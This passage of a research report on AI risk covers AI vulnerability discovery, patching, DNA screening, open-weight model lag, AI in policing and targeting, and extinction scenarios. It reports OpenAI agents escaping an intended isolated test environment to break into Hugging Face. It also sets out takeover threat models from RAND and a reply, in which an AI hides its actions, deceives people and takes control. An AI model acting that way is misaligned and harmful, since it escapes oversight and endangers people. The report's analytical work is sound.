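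Early results were impressive where developers could fix their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in a previous version. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had a harder time. In a May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to these maintainers, who had patched 75. Some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic said progress now depended on how fast people could check and patch flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

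By November the gap was much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic said it had found. Anthropic's public ledger listed only 7,349 of them and marked 217 as fixed. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

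These figures imply that maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about, but the true share is probably higher. VulnCheck, a security firm critical of the project, had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. Nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries were less than eight weeks old. Even so, Anthropic had added only 15 fixes since September, and thousands of the older entries had been waiting since before then. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained in June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

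Many reports also waste the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, and his colleagues assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on the other nine. Unlike an attacker, who can drop a false lead and try the next one, a maintainer has to investigate each report in case it is real.

The ledger offers some weak evidence in defenders' favour. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck thinks other people found and fixed these flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, different searchers often find the same flaws, as Garfinkel and Dafoe expected of highly optimised tools. But attackers could also find the flaws while reports wait, and some of the duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic listed twice.

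### What attackers did in 2026

The number of publicly recorded security flaws roughly doubled in 2026. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November and another register listed 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). In June, forecasters had expected about 66,000 for the whole year. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the rise, though Help Net Security says some of it came from organisations adding old records and from overall growth in software.

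The share of recorded flaws that attackers use has stayed steady at about 1.4%, so when the number recorded doubles, defenders face twice as many exploited flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones during the year. It had added nearly 500 of them in the first half, so the monthly pace seems to have more than doubled after June.

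Other counts show a smaller rise or none. Google's researchers found that attackers exploited an average of 18 new flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). The US government's list showed no increase by July, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). These lists apply very different standards. Microsoft counts about 2,000 exploited flaws since 1999, not many more than VulnCheck added in 2026 alone.

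Google's breakdown fits the slow-patching version of the model. Attacks on zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, although they jumped to 22 in August. Most of the growth came from already public flaws that attackers had quickly learned to use, possibly with AI. So better searching has given attackers more public flaws to use against people who patch slowly, but not yet many more secret ones.

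Many people patch slowly. For flaws that attackers are known to use, the median time to patch is 87 days, according to a Moody's study described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (2026). VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Users therefore typically used to install a patch before the first attack, but may now install it just after. This comparison is rough because the two medians come from different firms and cover different sets of flaws. Still, it suggests that users patch in time only around half of the flaws that matter, which is close to the level at which better searching stops helping defenders.

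Averages also obscure how slow some defenders are. Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities* reports Microsoft data in which the median time to patch was about two weeks for Windows workstations but more than a year for some network equipment. Among customers of the security firm Detectify, public-sector organizations fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, while makers of consumer goods fixed 46.2%, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026).

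Attackers haven't made more use of all this, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests the reason is that there were already more flaws than they could exploit. If so, doubling the number of flaws makes little difference by itself, and the greater danger is AI that does the attacker's work. According to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), the security firm Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and that people still chose the targets.

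An incident in July showed what greater capacity to attack could look like. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for a security test and had meant the agents to stay inside an isolated environment. Business Standard reports that the intrusion took hours and that a person would probably have needed weeks. No criminal was involved, and Moody's knew of no criminal campaign on a comparable scale. But the incident is stronger evidence of what AI agents can do than a test score, because they got into a real company that had not agreed to be a target.

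Moody's says attackers haven't done the same mainly because computing costs are high and access to frontier models is restricted, and it thinks both barriers are temporary. It cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open-weight models trail frontier models in hacking by four to seven months. That gives an organisation that patches in 87 days enough time, but is little help to one that takes more than a year.

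Once a flaw is public, defenders may have almost no time before attackers try to use it. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a device that supermarkets use to control refrigeration. According to Clubic, VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database, and attackers are now exploiting two of the 14. The manufacturer has issued no patches for the device since March, so owners can only keep it off the open internet and plan to replace it.

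### Could cyberattacks alone devastate a civilisation?

Cyberattacks already cause serious physical damage. Attackers sabotaged the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, and France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. They broke into equipment including XWEB controllers, according to Clubic. Spoiled food is expensive, but other shops stay open and engineers can repair or replace the refrigerators.

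Losses from cybercrime are far below Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. Anthropic puts them at perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, which is less than half of 1% of world GDP. They would have to grow more than a hundredfold, and stay at that level for over a decade, to match the halving of world GDP in his definition.

A long blackout is the most plausible way for a cyberattack to kill huge numbers of people, since water pumps, hospitals and food distribution all need electricity. To approach Bostrom's threshold, attackers would have to black out several of the world's largest countries for months. They would need to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, on many grids that run different systems, and keep doing so while engineers worked to restore power. AI could make it easier to attack many different systems at once, as could a flaw in widely shared software.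 But hackers mostly damage software and data, which people can restore from copies, and the factories and workers remain.

So cyberattacks alone seem very unlikely to devastate a civilisation. This judgement is based more on the reasoning above than on evidence, because nobody has attempted such an attack. Cyberattacks are more dangerous as part of something larger, such as a nuclear crisis or a coup.

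### Why the lessons from software don't carry over to biology

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but the two conditions under which defence eventually wins are a useful guide. Defenders can sometimes meet the first, because a good vaccine protects most people who receive it. The second is much harder to meet, because the number of possible pathogens is enormous, while a program has a limited number of flaws. Nobody could vaccinate everyone against every possible pathogen in advance. When an AI finds a flaw in software, the developer also learns roughly what to fix, but people can know that a virus is dangerous long before they have a treatment. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very good model of proteins may not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody designed with a weaker model.

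A software company can send a patch to a billion devices overnight for almost nothing, but a vaccine has to pass trials, factories have to make every dose, health workers have to deliver it, and people have to agree to take it. Computer worms spread by themselves, as pathogens do, but their victims can disconnect a machine, wipe it and restore it from a backup. Bengio and colleagues mention one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

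Biology also favours defenders in some ways. A hacker can try thousands of times with little effort, while a biological attacker needs months of laboratory work. In the largest trial so far, AI gave novices little measurable help with that work. A defence against an epidemic can also work without being complete. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects three others, but if two measures each halve transmission, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Patching half of a computer's flaws gives much less protection.

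### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can help prevent outbreaks by checking whether an order matches a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that interest in screening began after scientists made poliovirus chemically in 2002. Screening has been voluntary for most of the time since. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win business from those that don't.

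On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, under which anyone who receives federal money for research in the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test whether the screening works. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding at once and remain ineligible for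 up to five years.

The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A group like Aum Shinrikyo, which paid for its own research, would face no new rule as a buyer. The policy would help in such cases only if suppliers that also serve government-funded buyers chose to screen everyone. It would apply more directly to an attacker like Bruce Ivins, who worked inside a government-funded programme, but such people often already have access to dangerous organisms.

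*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which relays reporting from *Science*, describes further problems raised by Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. The policy applies only in the United States, does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and does not block ways of getting a dangerous pathogen without buying synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but notes that NIST has a lot to do quickly and no certainty of funding. Screening also relies mostly on comparing orders with lists of known threats, and Gammack warns that this becomes less reliable as AI designs sequences that look unlike anything in nature.

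Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every DNA supplier to screen every customer. Bills in both chambers would do much of this. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter supporting mandatory screening, as did leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

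Even incomplete screening could deter attackers. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set out targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80% of suppliers would screen orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both figures held for an order sent to a supplier at random, the chance of catching it would be about 72%. About 28% of such orders would still get through, but a failed order would bring the attacker to the attention of the police. This estimate holds only if he can't tell which suppliers are careless, so Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to keep this uncertain.

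### Once an outbreak has begun

Gronvall considers screening one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural pandemics. Early detection is probably the cheapest way to make every later measure work better. Laboratories can notice a new disease before doctors do by looking for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers. If infections double every five days, finding an outbreak 30 days sooner means finding it at a sixty-fourth of the size.

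Even a very fast vaccine needs other measures to slow an outbreak until it is ready. The first well-tested Covid-19 vaccine received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was a record by a wide margin. Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted a goal of 100 days. In that time, an outbreak that started with 1,000 infections and kept doubling every five days would reach a billion infections, though real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and become immune. AI can shorten the design stage, but that stage took only days for some Covid-19 vaccines. Trials and manufacturing took most of the year, and AI has less effect on them.

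Cleaner indoor air, one of the technologies Buterin wants to speed up, could provide some of that time. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps remove or kill many kinds of airborne germs, so they can work before anyone has identified the disease. They would do much less against a disease that spread by touch or through water. They also have to be in place before the outbreak. Building owners would pay for them, but most of the benefit would go to people whom visitors would otherwise have infected later. Many organisations would have to install filters to cover a country's schools, offices and trains, whereas Mozilla could patch Firefox on its own.

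## Is control over advanced AI concentrating or spreading?

Who controls advanced AI affects whether defenders get the best models before attackers do. It also affects the risk of a coup, since Forethought thinks a small group would struggle to take over a country in which everyone had the same AI. "Control" can mean building the best models, being able to use them, or commanding the armies, police forces and ministries that adopt them. One kind of control can concentrate while another spreads. For example, a few companies could build every leading model but sell access to anyone who paid. A government might still gain far more from that access than its citizens did, because it has an army and a police force to use it with.

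### Who builds the best models

There is no agreed count of frontier developers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five of the leading developers use. Several more developers, mostly Chinese, are some months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led a broad index of tests with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between.

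The group is small largely because computing power is so expensive. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will make $770 billion of capital investments this year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of everything sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

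The companies that build AI models don't always own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied mainly on larger companies' data centres, though Epoch AI notes that both reportedly want to invest in their own. Most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the top developers. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding computing power faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. After that, their computing power could grow only about as fast as chip production, which might give their rivals a chance to catch up.

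A large lead in computing power also keeps a company ahead for less time than one might expect. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with roughly an eleventh of the training computation, by Epoch's estimates. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it were several times too high, Moonshot would have come close to OpenAI's result with much less computation. Access to scarce chips therefore helps a company reach a given level first, but does much less to stop others from reaching it later.

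Most published comparisons cover only publicly available models, so they miss any that companies hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that appeared to be four months behind would really be seven. Outsiders can't easily measure this hidden lead, and it matters most for the fear that insiders alone will have access to the strongest AI.

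### How far behind open-weight models are

A company can cut a customer off from a closed model, but it can't recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is therefore a rough measure of how long a company or government can control who uses a new AI capability.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to ten. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long each open model took to reach a score a closed model had already achieved. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. For hacking, it puts the average lag at six to seven months in October.

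Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. In May, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, similarly found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model was eight months behind the American leaders on CAISI's tests, some of which were secret, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's own published results. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so secret tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work.

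The estimate Moody's cited of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, not how long the followers will take to match the leaders' latest advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, yet 18 points behind Fable 5.2 on the index that Tom's Hardware cites. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's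 machine. The best closed models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

An open model that is months behind the leading closed models can still do harm. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received them, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Open models are also becoming more useful for ordinary work. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's R1 attracted wide attention in January 2025 but nobody did economically valuable work with it, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming tasks as the leading closed models.

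Observers disagree about whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Tom's Hardware wrote that it may grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers are guarding their models' outputs more closely. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported in the same month that the lag had shrunk, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. A single test in one field is weak evidence about the overall lag.

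### What a six-month lag means

A given lag between open and closed models matters more when AI improves faster. METR measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete 50% of the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In November it estimated that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it slightly more than triples in six months. If the best closed model could handle 12-hour tasks, an open model six months behind could handle tasks of just under four hours.

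| Lag | Gap in task length if it doubles every 3.6 months | Gap if it doubles every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 3.1 times |

The slower rate comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which used earlier METR data. It estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, equivalent to a 1.74-fold gap in task length, and found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates had continued, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. But METR's newer figure suggests that the leaders are now improving at least as fast as open models were, in which case the gap wouldn't close.

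Whether the lag in months or the gap in ability matters more depends on the danger. If guiding a novice through making a virus takes a fixed level of ability, open models will reach that level one lag after the best closed model does, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Defenders have only those months to prepare. In a contest, such as one between a government's hackers and the people trying to keep them out, the side with the better model has the advantage, and a threefold gap could be decisive. A steady six-month lag could therefore put destructive abilities within reach of small groups while leaving the leaders well ahead of anyone who tried to resist them.

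### Learning from a stronger model's answers

One reason the lag is short may be distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many difficult questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Answers that were expensive to produce can then be reused. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that researchers in Shanghai did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba.

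At talks in July, American officials warned that some distillation by Chinese companies could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no firm commitments. In September, American officials accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too.

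Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Several leading Chinese developers deny that it explains their progress. Distillation also keeps followers dependent on the leaders, as the Shanghai researchers warned. A company can't distil a model it can't query, so distillation would do less to widen access if American developers kept their best models to themselves.

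The current crackdown won't clearly show how much distillation matters, because American companies tightened their defences against it in the same months that the US government tightened its controls on chips. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, either change could be the cause.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Access to models doesn't determine who gains political power from them. The most careful evidence that AI strengthens rulers is about facial recognition, an older and narrower technology than today's chatbots. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 with local police purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest rose in an area, the police there bought more of the technology the next quarter.

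It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy AI where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make AI look like the cause. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used weather that makes protest more likely, for reasons unrelated to how much AI the police own. They tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

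Where the police's stock of AI was one standard deviation larger, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where the police had also bought surveillance cameras, AI reduced it by at least half, but cameras without AI made no clear difference. Nor did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the results don't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments.

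The evidence is good but not overwhelming. In two of the four versions of the main test, the result falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The counts of unrest come from news reports, and China censors its press, though Beraja and colleagues argue that censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone. The study also measures local incidents, and a government can survive many of those. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

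The study's findings on police hiring are especially relevant to whether rulers can manage with fewer people. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new officers worked at desks instead of on patrol. AI seems to have replaced some officers who might have had to confront a crowd, but the police still needed staff to interpret what it found. Language models may be able to do some of that interpretation too.

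Control can also spread from one government to others. Chinese companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including software for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. More governments could then buy the technology and gain more power over their own citizens.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how far AI can reduce the staff needed for one military task. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the software US forces used to choose targets. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, and marks possible targets. It then suggests which aircraft or weapon to use and lets the user order the strike. Maven helped American forces hit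 more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about ten times as many as had been possible without it.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a ruler needed only 20 willing people where he once needed 2,000, far fewer would be in a position to refuse. But this comparison covers only the choice of targets. Crews still had to fly the aircraft, load the weapons and keep the ships at sea. The number of Maven users has also grown, from over 20,000 in May 2025 to perhaps 80,000 a year later, if Maven's maker, Palantir, is right about how fast it is spreading.

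CSIS says that analysts remain responsible for confirming the labels Maven's AI assigns. But The Decoder cites reports that the system also ranks targets and assesses whether there are legal grounds for a strike, a judgement that might lead an officer to refuse an order. People might have little time to check this work. If 20 people shared 1,000 targets equally and worked for 24 hours without a break, each would have about 29 minutes per target. With 2,000 people, each target could get 48 hours of one person's work. Nobody has published how many people checked targets on the first day of the war, and planners may have chosen many of the targets beforehand, so the real figures could be quite different.

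The pace later fell to between 300 and 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), but the total passed 13,000 in 38 days. On the first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a New York Times report that American investigators found the United States responsible. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven performed in the war, so outsiders can't judge how well people were checking its output.

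Anthropic's Claude is only one part of Maven, and much of the system grew out of older software for analysing video, so Defense One (2026) cautions against some early reports suggesting that the chatbot was picking the targets. How much people still decide doesn't depend on which company's model is involved. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that as such tools become routine, armed forces may give up human consideration for speed.

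### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the US military was using Claude in Maven, it was also in a dispute with Anthropic over how else it could use the model. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on keeping the existing terms' bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. President Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

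Court rulings have been mixed. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in March. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under another law, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). In late August, Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI, according to Fortune (2026). The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and the Washington case was still open at the time.

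The dispute shows that a company can act as a check on a government, as a reluctant general might. For a time Anthropic had leverage because Claude was the only frontier model running on the military's classified networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained of having been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised it would never happen again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply their models for those networks.

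Competition between developers has weakened each company's ability to block dangerous uses of AI, though it is usually considered a safeguard against concentrated power. If one company refuses a use it considers dangerous, a government can go to another. The government could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no company could refuse. That model would be several months behind the latest ones, but a system for watching citizens may not need the latest model.

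Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for speaking out, but it doesn't settle whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argues that people's privacy depends on "the whims of private companies" because Congress has failed to pass laws to protect it. A law would bind every supplier and every later president, unlike a contract, which binds only the parties that signed it.

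### Counting the people a ruler needs

The concentration of chips and unreleased models supports the view that a few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI. It also somewhat supports the fear that one state will pull far ahead, because the leading developers and most of the largest owners of chips are American. Open-weight models are only a short time behind the strongest models, which makes a lasting monopoly less plausible but makes it more plausible that small groups will obtain dangerous abilities. Evidence from Chinese police forces and American military targeting supports the view that AI lets rulers act with fewer people. But armies still need crews and mechanics, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that institutions change slowly.

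The lag is the easiest of these trends to measure, but measuring it can't show which view is right, because a widely available model can help an attacker, a citizen or a secret police force. To find out whether AI is concentrating political power, researchers would need to know how many people a government needs to carry out a given act of coercion, such as arresting 1,000 protesters or closing down a city, and how many refusals would be enough to stop it.

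Records of police hiring and the size of targeting teams partly show how many people it takes to carry out an order, but military exercises could show this better. An army could secretly tell a randomly chosen tenth, quarter or half of the participants to refuse an order, measure how much of the operation still went ahead, and repeat the exercise every year as it adopted more AI. If smaller and smaller groups could carry out the order despite the refusals, the warning about AI-enabled coups would become much more convincing, even if every citizen could download a good model. If the number of people needed stayed the same for several years while AI became much more capable, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

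## How long could the damage or the domination last?

A government that needs only a handful of people to carry out its orders could still fall within a few years, and a world that lost most of its people could still rebuild. How long the harm lasts after a disaster depends on whether enough people survive and can feed themselves. The length of a dictatorship depends on whether anything can still remove the rulers.

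### From mass death to extinction

Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation, the death of 15% of the world's people, is far from extinction. In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez studied whether much worse catastrophes would lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but infrastructure and the climate were unharmed, and still very unlikely if 90% died, with major damage to infrastructure and a nuclear winter. Even if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people, she thought it fairly unlikely.

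In the mildest case, she expects survivors to have a year to a decade of leftover food and goods, which would give them time to learn to farm. Between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers already. But she also cites the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 well-equipped explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

She is optimistic mainly because survivors would be scattered, so one group's bad harvest wouldn't affect the others. She supposes that eight million people survive and that each group, whatever its size, has a 99% chance of dying out.

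| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,000 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 800 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez finds a 99% failure rate implausible for the larger groups. But if only 8,000 people were left, in eight groups of 1,000, the same rate would again give a 92% chance of extinction. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

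The calculation assumes that each group's fate is independent of the others', as she acknowledges, but a worldwide catastrophe could harm all of them at once. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. Living in scattered groups also protects people less from an enemy who searches for them than from bad luck.

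### How long rebuilding might take

Humanity could survive a collapse and still take thousands of years to recover. Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* gives a rough estimate of 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500, by adding up three stages. Moving from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years in the Near East. Moving from early farming to a complex pre-industrial society typically took about 2,500 years, according to a study of 23 regional histories. Industrialisation took about another 500 years.

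This estimate may allow too much time for the first stage, because Rodriguez expects survivors to keep farming or soon relearn it. Without that stage, the total falls to about 3,000 years. Survivors might also recover faster if they find books and machines to copy. China cut the share of its workers in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using other countries' knowledge, though it could also trade with them.

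Jehn has more doubts about the last stage, industrialisation. It arguably began only once, in Britain, and spread from there, and people have since used up much of the coal and metal that is easy to reach. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial life is likely within a few thousand years, provided the collapse hasn't ruined the environment, but considers anything beyond that quite uncertain. If humanity never got further, the collapse would be an existential catastrophe even though people survived.

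### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could deliberately cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors.

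Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team did consider pathogens a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. An AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Montague's objection about real-world testing would apply to each pathogen in the combination.

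Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change wouldn't do this, since people could move towards the poles. An AI would have to produce and release the gases without international monitors stopping it.

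Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and couldn't happen by accident in any of these scenarios. An AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the study also concluded that AI could cause considerable devastation even if it was unlikely to kill everyone.

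Vermeer says a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, but Rodriguez thinks even 8,000 would probably die out. She puts the minimum needed to avoid inbreeding at 100 to 1,000 people, so a few thousand may be enough for that, but they would also have to survive droughts, disease and violence among themselves. If she is right, an AI could cause extinction without finding everyone.

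Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control would have billions of years to wipe out humanity. It could order some people to kill others, or have a few build weapons under a false pretext. It would also have little need to hide, which removes one of Vermeer's four requirements. This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single secret campaign, but it assumes that people who lost control would never regain it, which is also the main assumption behind the fear of permanent dictatorship.

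### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

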